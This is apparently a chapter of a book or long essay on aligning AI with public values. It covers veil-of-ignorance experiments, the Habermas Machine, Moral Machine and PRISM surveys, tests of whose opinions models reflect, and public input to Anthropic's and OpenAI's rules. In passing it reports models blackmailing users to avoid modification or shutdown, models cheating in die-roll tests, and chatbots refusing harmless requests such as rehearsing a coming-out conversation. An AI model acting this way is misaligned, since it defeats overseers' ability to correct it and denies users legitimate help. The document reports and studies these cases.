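Rawls's veil of ignorance, which keeps people from favouring their own group, offers another protection for minorities. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants in total. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money. Each member had their own field, and some fields had many more trees than others.

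An AI assistant would also harvest trees, and the participant chose the principle it would follow. It could help the most disadvantaged players, or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Half the participants chose before learning which field they had, and half afterwards. They then saw the harvest, explained their choice, and said which principle they would want if they moved to a different field.

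People behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off in four of the five studies. In the second study, with 890 participants, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6. An effect of that size would raise the share of people making the choice from 50% to about 72%. In the other three studies that found the effect, the estimates ranged from 2.2 to 9.3, though the highest came from a small study and is very uncertain.

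This fits Rawls's prediction better than Harsanyi's prediction that people would maximise the total. Weidinger and colleagues also found that references to fairness in people's explanations predicted their choices much better than their attitudes to risk did. But people gave these explanations after choosing, and may have cited fairness because it sounds better than fear of getting the bad field.

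The wording of the principles also seems to matter. The fifth study replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the results, and the veil no longer had a significant effect. With 235 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, if people choose differently when they read the word "disadvantaged", whoever writes the descriptions has some influence over the result. Participants also had only two options and couldn't choose a mixture. Weidinger and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people favoured one that maximised the total as long as nobody fell below a minimum.

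The most useful result is that people who had chosen to help the worst-off were more likely to keep that principle against their own interest if they had chosen it behind the veil. In the second study, some participants who had chosen this principle had to imagine moving to a good field, where it would no longer help them. Of those who had chosen behind the veil, 66% kept the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. The veil had no such benefit for the principle of maximising the total. When people who had chosen that principle imagined moving to a poor field, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the other group kept it.

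So the veil can produce a choice that many people still accept when it stops benefiting them, although a third of them changed their minds. But the second choice was hypothetical, and no money depended on it. The other three members of the group were computer programs, so no real person had to live with a principle that someone else had chosen. In most of the studies, participants believed the programs were people.

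### A machine that drafts common ground

Voting works well when the options are already set, but people who argue about immigration may not agree on what the options are. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write statements that a divided group could endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of communicative action inspired it.

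Members of a small group first write their own opinions on a question. The model uses these to draft a group statement, the members write critiques of the draft, and the model revises it in response. To train the model, Tessler and colleagues collected several rounds of data from people and used reward modelling, which RLHF also uses, to maximise the group's approval.

The experiments involved 5,734 participants from the United Kingdom and covered divisive subjects such as Brexit, the minimum wage and universal childcare. People preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the process. Reading one another's opinions alone didn't have this effect, so learning what others thought doesn't by itself explain the convergence.

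Tessler and colleagues report that the model gave dissenting views a prominent place in the statements rather than echoing the majority and ignoring the rest. They also acknowledge that the method has risks and needs safeguards to keep debate fair and inclusive.

A harder problem is that people can endorse a statement without agreeing about what to do. Everyone in Baum's village might accept that "the shuttle should balance speed against air quality", since nobody loses anything until someone sets the speed. The high ratings for clarity and information suggest that the model's statements weren't just vague, but a statement can describe a disagreement clearly without settling it. Participants also gave up nothing by approving a statement, and someone who endorses a paragraph about the minimum wage may feel differently when her employer cuts her hours.

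*Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM commentary on the study, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational parts of democratic debate. If two neighbours send their opinions to a machine and approve its summary, they may never hear each other's reasons. It is also unclear how well the method works outside these experiments. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that, despite much speculation, relatively little empirical work has tested how well language models support deliberation.

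### Asking the people who lost

People can vote for a norm or approve a statement that is unfair to those who do worst under it. To find out whether it is fair, we need to ask those people once they know what they have lost. They may still reject a fair rule, as a thief may object to returning what he stole, so we also need to ask for their reasons.

Researchers could get closer to this by combining the existing designs. For example, players in Koster and colleagues' game could vote on the rules before learning whether they will be the head or a tail, as in the veil experiments. They could then play for real money with other people and say afterwards whether the rule was fair. If most heads still accepted a rule that had taken coins from them, that would be much better evidence of its fairness than support from a majority made up of tails. The experiment should also include groups with one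 poor player, because she would have neither the votes nor the coins to defend herself.

Even then, the result would speak only for the people who took part, so Baum's question of standing would remain.

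## Surveys of people and of models

The people who tested the Habermas Machine all came from the United Kingdom. Surveys can reach more people in more countries, and researchers have used them to measure how much people in different countries agree about what machines should do. They have also asked language models survey questions to see whose answers the models' answers resemble.

### Forty million imaginary crashes

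The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asked whom it should spare. In one example from Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, three elderly people are crossing the street and two adults and a child are in the car. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million of these decisions, in ten languages, from people in 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied in the number, age, sex and social status of the people at risk, and in whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

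The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three clusters. The western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. According to Sophos' *Self-driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice in a crash* (2018), the eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the southern cluster includes Latin America and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was weaker in the eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the southern one.

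These results describe people who chose to visit the website, most of whom were young, male and college-educated. MIT News reports that 491,921 participants gave details about themselves, and that preferences didn't differ markedly by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion. This is somewhat reassuring, but it only compares visitors with each other, and people of different ages who enjoy online dilemmas may have more in common with each other than with people who don't.

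We couldn't learn what a car should do even from a perfect sample. Participants also tended to spare people of high social status, but few of us would want a car to run over a homeless man to save an executive. In 2017 a German government ethics commission said that cars must not choose between people by personal features such as age or sex. This rules out sparing the young, one of the three most popular preferences, but the survey doesn't show that the commission was wrong. It does suggest that a government with such a rule should expect public anger when a car hits a child and spares a pensioner.

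The website also gave visitors no way to say that the car should ignore age. Someone with that view still had to save one group or the other, and her choice went into the data as a preference about who should live.

### What people ask of a chatbot

Developers who train chatbots on human ratings often know little about how the raters differ from everyone else. Two public datasets are meant to fill this gap. One is PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples that match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants answered a survey, talked to several language models and rated the models' responses.

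Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) contains almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. Before collecting it, Meta's researchers found that people's preferences in these countries varied much more than the answers of 21 language models did. If a model offers two answers with similar outlooks, raters who disagree with each other can't show it by choosing between them. The researchers therefore prompted the model to write deliberately different answers. The theorems on aggregation take the list of answers as given, but a narrow list can keep disagreement from showing up in the votes.

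PRISM also asked people to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI should always behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted the 1,500 replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared most often, in 49% of replies, followed by helpfulness and friendliness (23% together), usefulness and politeness (22% each), and safety (21%).

People who explained what they meant by truthfulness wanted different things, even though it looks like the beginning of a consensus. The table quotes some of their explanations, with invented examples of how a chatbot might respond if asked whether a vaccine was safe.

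| Idea of truth | Participants' words | Possible answer about the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | "factual", "accurate" | The rates of known side effects |
| All sides | "look at all available facts" | The case for and against, with no verdict |
| Trusted authorities | "use only reliable sources" | What health agencies have concluded |
| Sound procedure | "peer-reviewed" | What the published trials found |
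| Unwelcome truths | "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge" | Claims that the agencies play down or reject |

Some of these answers are compatible, since a chatbot can give the side effects, cite the trials and report what the agencies concluded. But if one user wants the agencies' conclusion treated as settled and another wants dissenters given equal weight, the chatbot can satisfy both only by answering them differently. One PRISM participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines, got factually correct replies and took them for propaganda.

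We don't know how common such conflicts are. Most people who asked for truthfulness used words like "factual" or "correct", and they might accept several of the definitions. The replies averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Sorting the replies was also partly subjective. When a second person independently sorted a tenth of them, the agreement score was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The small gaps between the values in second to fifth place therefore mean very little.

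On other subjects, people disagreed openly. Of the 229 people who mentioned how human an AI should seem, 131 wanted it to seem human, 76 didn't, and 22 had mixed feelings. Some wanted emotional support or even a virtual friend, while others found the idea creepy. About two thirds of those who mentioned guardrails, the limits on what a chatbot will discuss or do, wanted them. Nearly a quarter objected, often calling them censorship. One participant had tried to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, but the chatbot refused to play the parent.

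Many participants attached conditions to their wishes, such as wanting no abusive language "unless expressly requested". A choice between two answers can't record a condition like this. However, PRISM's question invited people to say how the AI should adapt to different contexts, which probably encouraged such conditions.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the conversations. They found factual claims in 12 replies, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. Training on such choices could make a chatbot less truthful even though its users want the truth. Two cases are too few to show how often users choose this way, and the models date from 2023. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also take the persistence of errors in well-funded models as evidence that training fails to identify what people want, but a developer may know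 that users want accuracy and still be unable to deliver it.

### Measuring whose opinions a model shares

Since people disagree this much, we can ask whose opinions a model's answers most resemble. The usual method is to give the model multiple-choice questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with the public's. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) did this with American surveys. Its measure of similarity is based on the *earth mover's distance*, the least shifting needed to turn one set of answers into the other.

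Suppose that 40% of a country strongly agrees with a statement, 30% agrees, 20% disagrees and 10% strongly disagrees. A model answers "agree" every time. To match the country, we would have to move 40% of its answers one step towards "strongly agree", 20% one step the other way, and 10% two steps the other way. The distance is

0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 steps.

The largest possible distance on a four-point question is 3 steps, so the similarity is 1 − 0.8/3, or about 0.73. A model that always gave the most popular answer, "strongly agree", would have a distance of 1 and a similarity of about 0.67. To get a perfect score, a model would have to give each answer as often as the country's respondents do.

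The measure is more useful for finding out whether a model's answers lean towards one group's views than for setting a target. A model with a perfect score would strongly disagree with the statement in one conversation out of ten, whoever was asking, and that isn't obviously what we want from a chatbot.

Santurkar and colleagues found that the models of the time differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal and well-educated people. In the same year, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's answers with international surveys and found them closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Developers have since replaced all these models, and later research has raised doubts about the method.

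Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' dataset. They changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or by asking for the option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries' answers was 0.114, about a third of a step on a four-point question. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than this. The same model might therefore appear near one country when "strongly agree" is listed first and near another when it is listed last.

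Khan and colleagues' test shows that one questionnaire in one format isn't enough to say whose opinions a model shares. But pollsters have long known that people's answers also depend on a survey's format. The test compared the models' shifts with the differences between countries and didn't measure how much people would have shifted, so it doesn't show that models are less consistent than people.

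They also told models to answer as people from a particular country would. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. A prompt that software had tuned on half of the questions reduced this to 1.9. Even then, another country's survey answers were, on average, a better guide to what people in a country think than the models' answers were. Some of the gap may arise because a country's average can fall between two options, while a model has to pick one.

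Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving people from one country and people from another, and reported that it valued lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues later found a similar hierarchy among 11 countries when the model had to favor one side, but it chose the neutral option every time when they added one.

The neutral answer may be as misleading as the hierarchy, so it doesn't show that the hierarchy was an illusion. A model could learn to output that all lives are equal and still favour some nationalities when it has to choose, such as when ranking applications for emergency aid. Baum's villagers were similarly inconsistent when they voted for slow cars but drove fast. A designer who wants to know how a model will rank applications should test it on that task.

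### The models' picture of America

Newer studies still find that models represent some populations better than others. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers for different countries with survey data on six cultural dimensions. The models' answers for all the countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale, while the countries' actual survey scores were more spread out. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of others.

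*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) examines what models assume when a prompt doesn't name a country. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated how appropriate people would find 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party, first with no country named and then for each of 90 named societies. For three of the models, the ratings with no country named were closest to the same model's ratings for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was second closest.

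The models seem to answer as if the user were American, but their default ratings were not especially close to the ratings Americans gave. When the researchers ranked all 90 societies by how close their real ratings were to a model's defaults, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model.

A national average can also misrepresent a country's people. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found that judgements shifted more with the country and the situation than with the age or gender of the people involved, but that people in the same country also disagreed. A model that learned each country's average perfectly would still be wrong about many of the people who live there.

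### Predicting what people will approve of

Other researchers test how well models can predict people's judgements. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. Americans rated each scenario from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Four models then predicted the average ratings.

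GPT-4.5's predictions were off by 0.68 points on average, closer to the average ratings than any of the 555 participants' own ratings were. When the researchers rounded the predictions to whole numbers, as people's ratings had to be, each of the four models still did better than at least 96% of participants, and the best did better than 99.6%.

However, the comparison favours the models, because people gave their own ratings while the models predicted the average. Suppose half of the participants rate a scenario 9 and half rate it 1. The average is 5, so a model that predicts 5 has no error, while every participant is off by 4 points without having made a mistake. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference in tasks but argue that people who judge whether something is appropriate are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is.

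A 2026 follow-up by the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this advantage by asking 320 people to estimate the average too. Six models still did clearly better than the average person. People tended to give extreme answers, as if a behaviour had to be either right or wrong. But different people made different mistakes, so combining their estimates improved accuracy greatly. Combining the models' estimates helped little, because the models made similar mistakes. Mixtures of people and models were the most accurate.

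Mistakes that models share matter more when millions of people rely on a few of them. GPT-4.5 predicted that Americans would rate reading in church 2.7, but they rated it 6.4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the model's prediction reflected private reading during the service, while people thought of hymns and scripture. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low, so asking another chatbot might not have helped.

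### Beyond the United States

Both of these studies covered only American norms. For their test in 90 societies, Eriksson and colleagues compared the models' estimates with survey responses from 25,422 people, reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. The models typically estimated the differences between societies to be slightly less than half their real size.

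The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more permissive about a given behaviour. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. GPT-5 reached 0.62 for kissing on the mouth but only 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which would give models more to learn from.

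Models predict American norms very well but differences between countries badly, probably because societies agree about most everyday behaviour. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, by the survey's researchers, states that people everywhere care about avoiding harm, keeping their dignity in formal situations and acting in ways that make sense in context. A model can therefore do well in every country without knowing much about any of them, as in this invented example, which uses the survey's scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

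| Scenario | Country A | Country B | Model's guess for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking at a party | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Laughing at a funeral | −2.0 | −1.8 | −1.9 |
| Kissing in a park | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Within each country, the model's guesses correlate with the real ratings at about 0.95. But the model fails on the one question a visitor from country A to country B would need to ask.

Unlike the results for opinions, these findings didn't depend much on the wording. Eriksson and colleagues asked the question differently and also tried a scale from 0 to 100, and every model still made societies look too similar. Prompts in the local language helped a little, but not with Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which had used the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models detected how the two countries' ratings differed, in either English or Arabic.

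The survey's samples weren't nationally representative, and on average 70% of each society's participants were students. However, the students' average ratings were almost the same as those of all participants, and asking GPT-5 about students specifically barely improved its predictions. The models were also more accurate for richer and more developed societies. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios, so it may not show that the models have learned more about rich countries.

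### Knowing a norm and following it

A model that can predict what people disapprove of may still do those things. Haggstrom (2025) makes this point about the American results in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, objecting to a blog post in which some of the researchers conflated a model's knowledge of norms with its inclination to follow them. He cites experiments in which models blackmailed users to avoid being modified or switched off, and has little doubt that the models could identify this as contrary to social norms. He also quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with imperial China, where candidates for office wrote essays on Confucian ethics. Candidates could succeed by working out what the examiners wanted to hear, whether or not they would be honest officials.

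A test of whether a model follows norms has to give the model a task and a reason to break them. The die-roll experiments in the last section are therefore more direct evidence than a model's predictions of how people feel about a behavior. Models usually cheated in those experiments when asked to, although models that can predict how people feel about reading in church can presumably also predict how people feel about lying for money.

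A model also shouldn't follow every norm that it predicts correctly. If two men on holiday ask whether they can hold hands in the street, an assistant that can predict local opinion can warn them that passers-by may object. It doesn't have to express disapproval itself or refuse to help them plan the rest of their trip.

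## Writing a model's rules from public input

A chatbot that can predict many norms still needs rules about which ones to follow. Since 2023, a few developers and research groups have asked members of the public to help write those rules by proposing them or by comparing a chatbot's answers. The people running these projects have made nearly all of the many decisions needed to turn the public's responses into a trained model.

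### A constitution chosen by vote

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used public input to train a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they collected rules from 1,002 American adults. The sample represented the country's adults by age, gender, income and region. It excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

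Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and they generally had to vote on 30 statements before proposing one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

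The researchers kept 275 of the statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, as well as proposals they thought a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as having the AI report illegal activity. That was a fair technical judgement about a chatbot that could only talk, but it would be wrong about an agent that could send email.

Software grouped participants by how they voted and found two groups. Each statement's *group-aware consensus* is the estimated share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. The researchers used this measure instead of a simple vote count, which could have let a large group overrule a small one. The example below uses invented votes and assumes that group A makes up 65% of participants.

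| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

With the cut-off that the researchers used, about 0.72, the second statement enters the constitution and the more popular first one doesn't.

This protects only the minorities the software detects. Suppose a tenth of each group is disabled, and disabled people reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it is included. The score also depends on the number of groups. If the software had found three groups, a statement with 86% support in each would have scored 0.64 and missed the cut-off.

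The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they wanted the two documents to be comparable and thought training was more likely to work if the lengths were similar. They then merged overlapping statements by hand and rewrote them as instructions. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

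*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that this is still a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants chose also govern those who disagreed. Any single set of rules governs some people who disagree with it, and these votes showed little open conflict. For the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points. But short statements are easy to agree on, and people who endorse the same word can want different answers, as the PRISM replies about truthfulness showed.

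### How the public's rules changed the model

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. They also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often described behaviour to avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

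| Test | Public's rules | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness score | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness score | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, the system that chess players use, based on people's choices between the models' answers. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, so raters slightly preferred Anthropic's rules on harmlessness. (The paper's table calls this score "harmfulness", but its text treats a higher number as better.)

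The model with the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

More surprisingly, this model's answers resembled the American public's opinions slightly less than the other model's did. On Santurkar and colleagues' survey test, it scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group. Huang and colleagues think it scored lower because it declined to give political opinions more often, probably as a result of the public's wish for impartiality. So people may not want a chatbot to hold the same opinions they do, and a model that follows their wishes can look less representative.

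The same model gave fuller answers to questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's rules refused to answer.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests directly measures whether a model obeys its constitution. They wrote some of the prompts to bring out differences. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

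The constitution also doesn't rank its principles, which include preferring the friendliest response and preferring the most objective one. Those may be different responses if a user shares a bad poem, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts.

Anthropic decided what reached its customers, and the participants had no vote on which of their principles the company would keep. The public's model was an experiment, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about disability rights drawn from this research.

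### Asking which value is wiser

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues that the statements collected through Polis are too vague to guide a model. One was "The AI should be fun", and two people who vote for it may hold different values. *C3AI* cites an experiment that gives this criticism some support. A few general principles produced fairly harmless assistants, but specific ones gave better control over the details of their behaviour.

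Klingefjord and colleagues propose an alternative, *moral graph elicitation*, which they tried with a representative sample of 500 Americans. They used three deliberately divisive prompts, one about abortion advice. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what mattered in replying to the prompt and recorded the result on a *values card*.

A value here is something a person looks for when making a choice and cares about for its own sake. If you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you want it to be open and to have an atmosphere where you can talk intimately, but only the atmosphere is a value.

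Participants then compared two cards and said which value was wiser in that situation. These judgements form the *moral graph*, in which each link leads from one card to a card judged wiser for the same context. A model could use the graph to find the wisest values for a user's problem.

If a Christian girl asks a chatbot whether to have an abortion, one participant might want a "pro-choice" answer and another might want her to follow her religious leader. The values behind these positions can be easier to reconcile. The first participant might want to help her make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and the second might want to help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. A chatbot can do both in one reply, but someone who thinks the reply should prevent the abortion won't accept that as a compromise.

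In the trial, 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, without anyone having to decide in advance who the experts were. This is an advantage over counting votes, which gives someone who has lived through a situation no more influence than someone who has only read about it.

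It also creates a new risk that people will judge a value wiser because it sounds more thoughtful on the card, which a language model helps to write. The comparisons could also form a circle, as Condorcet's majorities can.

Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model to future work. The participants approved of the interviews and the graph, but they never used a chatbot that followed the graph, and no developer had promised to build one.

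### How OpenAI compared its rules with public views

OpenAI started from the rules it had already written. It ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people before revising its Model Spec in February 2025, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that these studies informed some of the changes. A fuller study followed that August.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Around a third lived in the United States, and others in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

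The participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking, scored criteria for judging answers, and wrote criteria of their own. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to reflect different opinions, and its model GPT-4o supplied the fourth. This helped to avoid the problem Meta's researchers had found with answers that are too alike.

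OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. Suppose it refers to pairs of answers, and people split 80 to 20 on every pair. Two people picked at random would then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and no single ranking could agree with participants more than 80% of the time, so OpenAI's rules would match their views as well as any rules could. If participants were nearly unanimous, the same 80% would mean that the rules often conflicted with a view almost all of them shared.

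The figure also depends on how the ranking model interprets the Spec. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which readers could apply in different ways. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on human preference data, so where the Spec gives little guidance, the model may have agreed with participants because of that training rather than the rules.

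OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed edits. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as people wanting a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher could not read a million people's responses with the same care.

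### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against its safety policy, practical constraints and changes it had already planned. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, gives the wording of one adopted change, which clarified an existing OpenAI rule. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't manipulate a person or group by exploiting their characteristics. The new text allows content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies to any topic, including a particular politician or party. A user could therefore ask for a speech in praise of a named candidate.

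OpenAI did not accept two more substantial requests. Many participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI thought the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale was too great. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its earlier intentions but that it needed more research and product work to provide safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports both decisions.

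The existing rule on erotica was rather confusing. As *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces it, the rule made an exception for creative contexts but also gave a refusal as the right response to a request for a steamy story set on a train. Participants who thought such a refusal was a mistake could cite this exception.

OpenAI had said that public input was less likely to change rules higher up its chain of command, especially the hard rules at platform level. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the February 2025 rules on erotica and targeted political manipulation at that level. The public therefore had the least influence over two of the rules it most wanted to change.

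The refusal on political content is the easier to defend. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a single letter that appeals to a voter's worries about his pension may look harmless. But a campaign that sends a different letter to each of ten million voters could do great harm, including to people who never receive one. OpenAI makes this argument itself, and nothing in the ranking task would have led participants to consider it.

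The decision on erotica is based on a similar gap in the study, since participants never had to weigh erotica against children's safety or the risk of emotional dependence. But that gap is also a reason to explain those risks to people and ask them again. OpenAI accepts that its method captured no trade-offs between principles and says people need more context and time to deliberate.

OpenAI also didn't show participants the final changes, so it can't be sure it interpreted their views correctly. It lists other limits, including the small sample, its own selection of prompts and the requirement that participants read English. It adds that people may find a heavily automated process less legitimate because they can't easily follow how it works. It published the data, so outsiders can check its conclusions or draw different ones.

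### Whose values the current documents follow

The first Model Spec, described in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, listed "Benefit humanity" among its objectives. The model was supposed to consider benefits and harms to a broad range of people, including content creators and the general public. By March 2026, benefiting humanity had become a goal for OpenAI and not for its models.

The version of 29 October 2026 has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and that it requires models to understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value. The Spec protects other people, such as a neighbour or a competitor, mainly through the limits on harm, so it is closer to direct alignment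 with safeguards than to societal alignment.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged but regrets that OpenAI removed a section telling the model to love humanity. He also notes that users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling side effects, which used to be at the highest level. This matters for societal alignment because an agent's side effects can affect people other than the user. But the change may have little practical effect, because users already had a lot of freedom here and most of the key limits on harm remain.

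According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version says models should also follow relevant social norms. Eriksson and colleagues' results suggest that models may do this badly outside the United States, in which case they may apply American norms to users in other countries.

OpenAI's employees still write the document. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and representatives of several departments approve the final version. OpenAI says many changes have come from public feedback, and it has invited comments on the new values and the trade-offs between them.

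Anthropic also writes its own constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. In the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to act, where it can, in ways that people with very different outlooks could reasonably accept. This is close to Gabriel's proposal, but Claude has to judge what those people would accept.

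Google DeepMind's researchers have run some of the most careful experiments on collective choice, including the Habermas Machine and tests of Rawls's veil of ignorance. They studied how people might agree on rules, but didn't have participants write rules for Google's chatbot, Gemini.

### Consultation without power

In 1969, the planner Sherry Arnstein described a ladder of citizen participation. On the lowest rungs, officials stage participation to win support for decisions they have already made. On the middle rungs, which she called tokenism, they inform and consult people but don't have to act on the answers. Citizens share or control the decision only on the top rungs. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies the ladder to AI and classifies user surveys and one-off consultations as tokenism.

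OpenAI's study belongs there, since the company could ignore any result. Collective Constitutional AI is harder to place because the votes largely determined which principles went into the experimental model, but Anthropic was not obliged to release that model or use its rules.

Some critics think such exercises can do harm. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) discusses *participation-washing*, in which a developer appears inclusive while using people's cheap or free labour and giving them no real influence. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), on public-sector AI, questions whether better procedures would solve the problem. It cites research showing that adding stakeholders doesn't change the structure of decision-making, and argues that even enforceable participation can leave institutions deciding what counts as input.

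The projects described here support that last point. OpenAI picked the prompts, and Huang and colleagues decided which proposals were irrelevant, but those choices didn't determine everything. Participants told OpenAI that they disliked its limits on political content and erotica. The company then had to explain publicly why it was keeping them, which it wouldn't have had to do if it had never asked for their views.

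*Living constitutions* (2026) takes the more moderate view that developers can legitimately ask for input without promising to act on it, but that participants should know whether they are deciding or only advising. For example, it would be misleading to say that OpenAI's participants voted on the Model Spec, when they only advised its authors.

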